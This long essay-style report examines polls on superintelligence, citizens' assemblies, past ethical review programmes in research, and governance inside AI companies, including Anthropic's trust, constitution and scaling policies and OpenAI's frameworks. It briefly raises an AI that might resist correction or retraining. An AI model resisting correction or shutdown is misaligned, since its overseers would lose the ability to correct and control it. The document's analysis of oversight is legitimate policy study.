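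The interviews took place between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that people disagreed about whether to develop it. Then 64 per cent said that nobody should ever develop it, or not until it was shown to be safe and controllable, including 30 per cent who said never. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

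Tegmark said the survey showed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that number by subtracting the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. This groups opponents of superintelligence with people who weren't sure and the roughly 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 per cent of respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent favoured an immediate pause, so many must have supported both. When pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national regulators second. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the people who knew least about AI.

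Polls that force a choice reveal more, because people have to give something up. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, recruited from opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which won easily against no regulation but lost heavily to mandatory safety standards.

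In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, without offering a milder alternative. The same month, the firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) for Politico. According to the Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("People want to slow the development of AI"), respondents to that survey chose between pausing AI development because AI was already advanced enough and continuing it because of the benefits to humanity.

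| Poll | Choice offered | For stopping or pausing | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI never, or not until safe; or normal or faster development | 64% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
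| Public First, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |

Support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent among the same voters when they were offered a better alternative. Yet 82 per cent of them agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People can hold both views if they regard proof of control as one of the mandatory standards. The 82 per cent figure is probably inflated, because people could agree with the statement without giving anything up. A campaigner could accurately quote the 82 per cent figure, and a company the 21 per cent figure, from the same survey.

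Competition with other countries matters too. Public First found that 44 per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured continuing, but nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Few Americans wanted companies left to oversee themselves, however pollsters worded the question. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent. So the Statement's second condition is clearly unmet in the United States, and no company can claim a popular mandate to build superintelligence. The evidence for a mandate to prohibit it is weaker, because support for prohibition depends so much on which alternatives pollsters offer.

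Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that no collective will exists apart from the procedures used to find it, and that ordinary polls collect unreflective opinions about options somebody else has chosen. They think such results should guide politicians without binding them.

### Asking people after they have deliberated

James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to get more considered answers. Organisers gather a representative sample, give its members information about an issue, have them discuss it in small groups, and ask the same questions before and after. The result estimates what the public would think if it had time to study the issue. The organisers still choose the options, and the millions of people who didn't take part may not recognise the result as their own view.

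Several such exercises have covered AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, as part of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab compared them with control groups. It also convened a forum with companies including Meta and Microsoft, where 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave, according to *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026).

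In November 2025, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland met and produced 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control. The EPFL AI Center published the proposals with a survey of 734 people in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), which it offers to policymakers as a "compass". At a one-day University of Edinburgh event in spring 2026, 99 participants discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Many came from government, finance and the health service, so they weren't a cross-section of the public.

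None of these groups had the job of deciding whether anyone should build AGI, and none is known to have changed a decision about building advanced AI. They show that ordinary people can produce detailed advice on the subject, but not that companies or governments will follow it.

Assemblies have more influence when a binding procedure follows. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional restrictions on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the question, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. A country could decide about superintelligence the same way. The process would take a year or two, so it would have to begin well before a company was ready to launch.

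### People who have no say

Even a perfect American referendum would leave out most of the people at risk. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the Statement argues that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. A country without an AI company can't regulate the developers or tax their profits, and its citizens can't vote out the government that licenses them.

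Some of these people might not vote for caution. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The question was about ordinary products, and online panels in poorer countries over-represent educated city dwellers. Still, people with poor hospitals and schools may have more to gain from AGI, and a fair worldwide vote could favour building it more than an American vote would.

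Future people can't answer a survey, but anyone born after an AGI launch would live with its results. If the launch went badly enough, nobody would be born after it.

The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists a global citizens' assembly alongside other options, such as linked dialogues around the world. If organisers chose 1,000 members by a lottery of the world's population, about 40 would be American and about 180 Indian. Organisers could ask some members to speak for future generations, much as the Japanese town of Yahaba asked groups of residents in 2015 to plan as if they were living in 2060.

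The assembly's main weakness is that it would have no power over the countries where the companies are. The US and Chinese governments could ignore its verdict unless they had agreed beforehand to be bound by it. Future people could not correct or replace the members who spoke for them. These members would also have to choose between the impersonal and person-affecting views, and that choice could determine whether they demanded a long delay or accepted an early launch.

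## How ethical review has been built into research projects

There may be no good time in a technology's development to hold a citizens' assembly on it. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology or give it up, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote in a passage that *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes, "control has become costly and slow".

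A technology becomes hard to control partly because people rearrange their surroundings to suit it, as Winner observed. Groups with an interest in keeping it also obstruct change, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, since nobody forecasts harm well. That advice counts against an AGI, which might resist correction.

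Since the late 1980s, funders and universities have tried to build ethical review into research while it is still going on, when its effects are easier to foresee than at the start and its course is easier to change than after the technology is in wide use. In Europe this is often called responsible innovation. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who wrote its best-known framework in 2013, ask researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, examine their own assumptions, involve outsiders and change course in response, which is the hardest of the four to arrange.

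### The Human Genome Project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988, James Watson, who led the US National Institutes of Health's part of the project, told a press conference that some of the budget would pay for research on the project's social effects. Many people feared that insurers and employers would turn away anyone with a gene for a serious disease, and the history of eugenics gave them good reason to worry.

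The programme became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". It began with 3 per cent of the NIH genome budget and reached 5 per cent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, the other American agency in the project, added 3 per cent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged an official about it at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum for the NIH. By the end of the 1999 financial year the two agencies had spent about $76 million on ELSI.

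Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists competed for grants and published their findings. A separate working group of experts convened task forces and drafted policy on issues such as privacy and health insurance. The scientists sequencing DNA didn't have to respond to any of this work or change their experiments because of it. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports that Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, complained that ELSI spent too much effort on the social consequences and too little on steering the research itself. He also thought that a programme housed inside the project couldn't criticise it independently.

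A dispute in 1996 supports his second complaint. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing its opinions, but said it needed some limits on its autonomy because it wasn't a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, asked for independence and suggested splitting the money equally between the science and its consequences.

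Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside evaluation. The evaluators found the group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended moving its policy work to a new committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group had stopped advising the project.

Dolan and colleagues leave readers to decide whether Collins meant to curb the group. They offer a kinder interpretation, that the evaluation moved the group's policy work to other committees, but concede that few of those were truly independent of the NIH. On either interpretation, the people whose work the group was examining could shut it down.

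### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, joined a nanotechnology laboratory as an observer and noticed that researchers make many small choices that affect society without thinking of them that way. He calls the attempt to influence these choices "midstream modulation". The midstream is the research and development phase, between the decision to fund the work and the sale of the result.

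Fisher's method is called Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and meets a researcher regularly to discuss a decision that the researcher has to make soon. They work through four headings:

- Opportunity: the decision to be made
- Considerations: what bears on it
- Alternatives: other ways of dealing with it
- Outcomes: what would probably follow from the likeliest alternatives

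Suppose a chemist has to choose a solvent. She might begin with its price and purity. When a visitor asks what other considerations matter, she might realise that somebody has to dispose of it. A less toxic solvent then becomes an alternative, and one outcome of choosing it is a slower reaction with safer waste. The visitor asks questions but isn't supposed to recommend the safer solvent.

Fisher distinguishes three stages in such a change. Social factors first affect the work without the researcher noticing. The researcher then becomes aware of them, and finally may alter the work on purpose. *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries* points out that the method, unlike some approaches to ethical design, doesn't explicitly aim to direct the outcome of research. The researcher alone decides what to do with the discussion.

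The main STIR project coordinated 30 studies in laboratories in 13 countries, according to the award summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Its core investigators were ten doctoral students, each of whom was to study and compare two laboratories, according to the annual report published by CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State.

In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) studied what changes the method produced in early-career scientists on a large German COVID-19 project. Five scientists began, and one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The other four answered the same interview questions before and after 12 weekly sessions.

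When asked at the start about the social aspects of their work, which had possible uses in air purification, one participant mentioned the security of the facility and keeping friends and family interested. The participant named project partners and collaborating companies as stakeholders. Afterwards, the participant talked about doing research that benefits society in return for public money, and counted anyone who uses public spaces as a stakeholder.

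That is a change in how a scientist thinks about a laboratory's work, which is easier than changing what the laboratory does. Yaddanapudi and colleagues also list changes in behaviour, including one participant's move "from trade-off to synergy" in relating science to society. But the study had four participants and no comparison group, and Fisher was helping to evaluate his own method. Someone who has spent 12 weeks discussing the social context of their work also knows what sort of answer the final interviewer wants. The study is better evidence that scientists find such conversations useful than that the conversations redirect research.

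### The SPICE stage gate

Reviewers had more influence over a British geoengineering project in 2011. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a study of whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as happens after large volcanic eruptions. Most of the work involved computer models and laboratory experiments. The researchers also planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a tethered balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk, to learn how a much taller version would behave in the wind.

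Britain's first field test of geoengineering equipment would have sprayed some water over Norfolk. This posed almost no danger to the climate, but people reasonably asked what the test was leading to, so the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, required the project to pass a stage gate first. At a stage gate, people with the power to stop a project judge whether it meets stated criteria before it continues.

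The council asked an outside panel, which Macnaghten chaired, to judge the researchers' answers to five criteria:

1. They had identified the main risks of the test, and these were manageable and acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. They would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
4. They had described its possible future applications and impacts, and had arranged to review them as new information came in.
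5. They had found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought of those applications and impacts.

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria, which the researchers largely satisfied in June 2011. The panel wanted more work on the other three. In September, the research councils postponed the test, which was weeks away, so that the team could consult more widely. Environmental groups had meanwhile organised an open letter demanding that the government cancel it.

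In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, announced that the team was abandoning the field test. His main reasons were that Britain had no agreed rules for geoengineering experiments and that two people involved in the project had earlier applied for a patent on similar delivery technology, a possible conflict of interest that some of the team hadn't known about. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

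The panel withheld approval but never issued a final refusal. During the delay, other problems came to light that persuaded the scientists to stop. The gate probably contributed to that decision, because without it the team might have flown the balloon that October. The protests and the patent also mattered, and one case can't show how much each factor contributed. Stopping was also fairly cheap, since the team lost only one part of a project with a total budget of about £1.6 million.

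### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was much larger and harder to stop. The European Union launched it in 2013 as a ten-year effort to simulate the brain and build computing tools for neuroscience, at a planned cost of around €1 billion. *Adapt or perish?* traces how European funders had by then moved from programmes modelled on ELSI towards responsible innovation. Because of this shift, the project had an ethics and society division from the beginning.

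The division's members included philosophers, social scientists and specialists in public consultation. They studied possible futures for brain research, held workshops with citizens and wrote formal opinions, including one on privacy and another on military, intelligence and political uses of neuroscience. Scientists in each part of the project served as ethics rapporteurs and passed on their colleagues' concerns. An outside advisory board also commented on the work. The opinions led to working groups on data governance and on dual use, meaning research that can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. In this respect the division had more effect inside the project than ELSI's grant-holders had on the sequencing laboratories.

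The most serious challenge to the project came from elsewhere, in an open letter that neuroscientists sent to the European Commission in July 2014. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 800, complained that the project was too narrow and badly run, threatened to boycott it, and asked for an independent review of its scientific quality and management. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, and the project changed its leadership structure and restored cognition research that its leaders had planned to drop from the core programme.

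The ethics division was designed to examine the consequences of brain research, so it is unfair to blame it for missing a dispute about scientific priorities. But that dispute was about whether the project should receive a billion euros in its existing form. The people who forced the question had reputations and laboratories outside the project and could refuse to take part.

### Making a grant depend on review

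Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has influence because it takes place when researchers need money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that the university's existing review boards protect people who take part in experiments, and that under federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research. Much AI research has no human subjects, so no board examined it before the ESR.

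An AI institute at Stanford agreed not to release certain grants until applicants had completed an ethical review. Applicants first write a statement, usually a page or more, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then say what principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies them. The review includes this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

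The institute first chooses, on scientific merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel has included computer scientists, doctors, historians and philosophers. It can recommend a proposal at once or ask the applicants to respond, which may start several rounds of discussion. It can also recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

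In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals. It asked the researchers for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals, or 39 per cent overall, and eventually supported all 41. One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the system with varied groups of students.

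The leaders of 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Of these, 58 per cent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. When interviewers asked for specifics, four of 16 researchers could name parts of their project they had changed, and two of those described the changes as significant. An engineer working on sensors in buildings was considering making privacy the main research question. Another interviewee said the panel's points about data collection might have mattered, but the review, though early, came after the data had been collected.

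The interview figures are probably a better guide than the survey's 58 per cent, because people can easily tell a surveyor that something influenced them. Both figures could be too high or too low. Six more interviewees expected changes but were at too early a stage to name them, while some people had applied for the grants partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey also left out the six large projects, which the panel had questioned most.

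Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that first adopted the review, told the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of research by November 2024. The most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). Loss of human control over AI isn't on the list. That may be reasonable for university projects with modest budgets, but such a panel mostly finds risks that its members and applicants already have in mind.

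### Impact statements at publication

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, introduced ethical review at a later stage, when researchers submit their papers. For its 2020 meeting, it required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Authors who thought the requirement didn't apply to them could say so. The organisers received more than 9,000 submissions, sent a handful to ethics reviewers, and reported rejecting four on ethical grounds.

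The following year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and issued ethics guidelines. Its reviewers accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Other conferences adopted similar systems, and the organisers of ICLR, another large AI meeting, screened 190 papers flagged for ethics in 2023. Studies have found that discussion of harms varies widely from paper to paper.

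An impact statement is a weak form of review because researchers write it after the research is finished. A conference can ask for a warning or refuse to publish, but asking for different training data would mean asking for a new experiment. Refusing to publish also has little effect on a company that wants to use a method rather than describe it. The requirement does reach thousands of researchers who would never choose to attend an ethics seminar.

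Authors also have little reason to be frank about possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) makes this point about grant applications, where funders often ask about impact in terms such as "public benefit", which encourage applicants to emphasize good effects. Stanford HAI suggested that the National Science Foundation ask directly about harms and have reviewers judge the answers.

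### Timing, power and independence

The programmes differ most in when the reviewers acted, whether anyone could stop the work as a result, and how much the reviewers depended on the people they reviewed.

| Programme | When review happened | Who could stop the work | Independence of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project (ELSI) | Alongside the science, from 1990 | The funding agencies, but ELSI had no formal way to make them act | Paid and overseen by the agencies running the project |
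| STIR | During laboratory work, for about 12 weeks | Only the researchers themselves | Separate funding, but the laboratory had to welcome them |
| SPICE | After the grant, before the field test | The research councils, on the panel's advice | Outside panel appointed by the funder |
| Human Brain Project | Alongside the science, from 2013 | The European Commission, not the ethics division | Paid from the project, with outside advisers |
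| Stanford ESR | After the choice of projects, before the money | The funder, on the panel's recommendation | Faculty at the same university |
| NeurIPS | After the research | The organisers, who could refuse to publish | Outside the research team, mostly in the same field |

The reviewers' power seems to have made the most difference. Plans changed most clearly at SPICE and Stanford, where reviewers could help delay something the researchers needed. The ESR never recommended refusing a grant in its first year, but applicants knew that it might. One recalled spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology because they didn't want the panel to embarrass them. ELSI had much less effect on how scientists did their work, even though it had far more money than the reviews at SPICE or Stanford.

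Early review is easier to act on, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, but the reviewers know less. SPICE dealt with this by putting the gate between two stages, so the panel could judge a specific experiment with a known design, and by asking for further reviews as information came in. Reviewers would have the most freedom at a single gate at the start of a long project, but they would also know the least about it. A series of gates is better, provided the project hasn't become too hard to stop by the last one.

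Independent reviewers may see less of a project. A visitor who spends 12 weeks in a laboratory hears about decisions that never appear in a grant proposal, but has to stay on good terms with the people making them. An outside panel can be blunter but sees only what applicants submit. Members of Stanford's panel faced a similar pressure because they were reviewing colleagues, so the first round of comments was anonymous and the chairs handled the later correspondence.

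No programme in the table had an ethical review that was at once early, powerful and independent. SPICE came closest, but the research councils had already funded the project when the review panel met, and the councils chose both the panel and the criteria.

### Whether to do the research, or only how

Most of these programmes took the research for granted. In its first call for ELSI proposals, in 1989, the NIH asked about society's concerns, the legal and ethical questions, lessons from precedents, the policy alternatives and how to involve the public. It didn't ask whether anyone should sequence the genome. That question had a reasonable answer, and the project's plans had already included a discussion of the ethical issues, but ELSI wasn't paying scholars to reopen it.

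The ESR reviews only proposals the institute already wants to fund, and aims to help researchers reduce the risks. Bernstein and colleagues regard a recommendation not to fund as a last resort. A medical researcher they interviewed said the review hadn't given enough help in deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms, which is close to asking whether the work should go ahead. The ESR has since said that it tells the funder when precautions aren't enough for the level of risk.

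A STIR session could in principle reach the same question, since dropping an experiment is one alternative to running it. But the method starts from a decision a scientist has to make within an existing project, and a junior researcher who concludes that the whole project is a mistake can do little about it except resign.

SPICE's fourth and fifth criteria came closer to addressing whether to proceed. Under them, the panel asked what the technology might eventually be used for and what people thought of that, which made it legitimate to discuss whether Britain should be preparing to dim the sun at all. But the panel could approve or hold back only the balloon test, and the research into particles continued. When researchers did stop to ask whether to proceed, as with recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference and with mirror life, the scientists raised the question themselves.

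Ethical reviewers are usually asked how to improve a project and seldom whether it should go ahead, because funders set up the review after choosing the project, and they define the reviewers' task as well as paying for it. But reviewers can also affect whether a project goes ahead if they may set conditions it has to meet. A project that can't meet a reasonable condition, such as having a credible plan for preventing misuse, should then stop, even if nobody ever voted on whether to do it.

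### Whether review makes a decision look legitimate

Critics go further and argue that such programmes exist to win acceptance for what their sponsors have already decided. The best evidence is Watson's remarks. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked." Andrews reported that he also said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had left the programme in anger, so her account deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the first remark. People inside and outside the project called its ethics budget an unavoidable political tax.

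Some bioethicists worried that paying ethicists through a project could weaken criticism of it. A scholar whose salary comes from the genome project may hesitate to attack it, and even one willing to do so will be busy studying how doctors should use genetic tests rather than whether the tests deserve the money. In Stanford's survey, 73 per cent of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. The survey doesn't show whether they thought so because they had removed the grounds for criticism or because the ethics panel's approval would help them deflect it.

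Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that scholars paid to look for the consequences of new technology exaggerate speculative harms, which misinforms the public and turns people against promising research. A programme could have both faults if it raised alarm about remote dangers without addressing the main decision.

Dolan and colleagues reply that ELSI research helped bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. The research also informed a report that became part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against patents on natural DNA. Before the programme, there was almost no literature for such policies to draw on. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, so she isn't a neutral judge, but these results are substantial, and they helped people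 who might otherwise have lost jobs or insurance.

The reply answers the charge that ELSI was merely decorative, but it doesn't answer Kitcher, because those laws govern what people may do with genetic information after scientists have produced it. Protecting people from the consequences is often the best policy when knowledge is harmful only if misused, as is true of most knowledge about the genome. It would be much less adequate for a technology that could do irreversible harm as soon as someone built it, because a law that applied only afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

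A fairer test of the charge is whether reviewers have ever blocked or delayed something their sponsors wanted. SPICE passes, because the research councils had to publicly announce that they were delaying an experiment they had paid for. ELSI's working group mostly fails, because its conflict with the director ended with the group's disappearance. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes that future geoengineering programmes spend 5 per cent of their budgets on ethics research independent of the project. This would meet the objection about salaries, but the project could still ignore the findings unless somebody had to respond to them before the next experiment.

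## Ethical deliberation inside AI companies

The largest AI companies raise their own money, so a funder's panel can't make them wait as Stanford's did. Most ethical review of AGI comes from people the companies employ, appoint or invite. Companies have tried advisory councils, unusual boards, written principles for their models and published safety rules. These arrangements differ in who can ask whether a system should be built, who has to answer, and who can stop the work.

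### Councils and ethics staff

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on problems such as facial recognition. Employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The members could have raised almost any question about Google's AI, but they had no power to make Google answer or to stop anything.

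In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the US military analyse drone footage. They questioned whether Google should do the work at all, and the company responded because it couldn't easily replace them. It decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

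Ethicists on a company's staff mostly influence how its models behave. The philosopher Amanda Askell, for example, was the main author of the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Staff who question the scale or pace of AI development have had less success. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on whether language models could be too big. Google wanted her to withdraw it, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed, though Google said she had resigned. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

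### Boards with legal powers

A board of directors can stop a project because it can replace the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its directors must therefore balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold them to this duty. The trust's five trustees have a single special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The share has no economic rights, so they gain nothing from a higher share price.

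The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it does not fully control. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust fills three seats by itself. Shareholders fill another three, in elections where Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. If the founders do control it, they could block a seventh director they disliked, leaving the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the founders.

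In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

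The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Trustees who thought a training run was wrong would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and those directors would then need a fourth vote. That is a slow way to stop one run, and the trustees could object in public more quickly. Doing so would embarrass a company that relies on its reputation for safety to recruit staff and win customers.

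OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has clearer powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A model can also do harm before its release, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026, and the power to halt releases may come too late to prevent that.

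A board's legal authority isn't enough if the staff won't accept its decisions. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board gave very little explanation, which made it hard for anyone to take its side. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A trust that tried to stop a launch would face the same problem if the founders and employees wanted to go ahead.

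### Principles for the models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. It describes its work as a bet that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining, accepts that reasonable people disagree, and apologises to its models in case it has already wronged them.

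Few companies have come as close as Anthropic to asking, in their own documents, whether AGI should be built. Anthropic says, roughly, that a better world would not build it this way, but that in this world Anthropic should. However, nobody at the company has to judge at a set date whether building AGI still looks like a good bet, and Anthropic doesn't say what would show that the bet had failed.

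The models can raise objections too. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and invites it to say where it disagrees with the constitution. But Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining, so Claude can decline a task but not stop a project. This limit seems right while nobody can verify a model's values. It would also be unwise to take comfort in a model's approval of its developer's strategy, since the developer trained the model.

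Companies have let the public help write such principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on them. That year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try similar methods. Participants could say how a model should behave, but nobody asked them whether the companies should build more powerful ones.

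### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of published rules that require an AI company to add safeguards or pause when a model's measured capabilities or risks reach certain levels. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one, so the Critical level can stop research as well as a product launch. OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group.

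Under this framework, OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for a testing programme, but they leave out much of what people disagree about. Testing a model cannot show whether eight billion people have consented to a risk or how much future generations should count. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

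Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone could not provide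 some of the later protections. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

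Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it is clearly ahead with such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its precautions match theirs. It makes no promise for the case that most worries critics of the race, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. A later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

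The original pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, so admitting this early has some merit. But the old wording gave employees and critics a definite standard, whereas it is hard to show that a company has failed to "strongly consider" something.

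The new policy does require Anthropic to answer a "should we" question regularly. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the trust. The board and trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already create. Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

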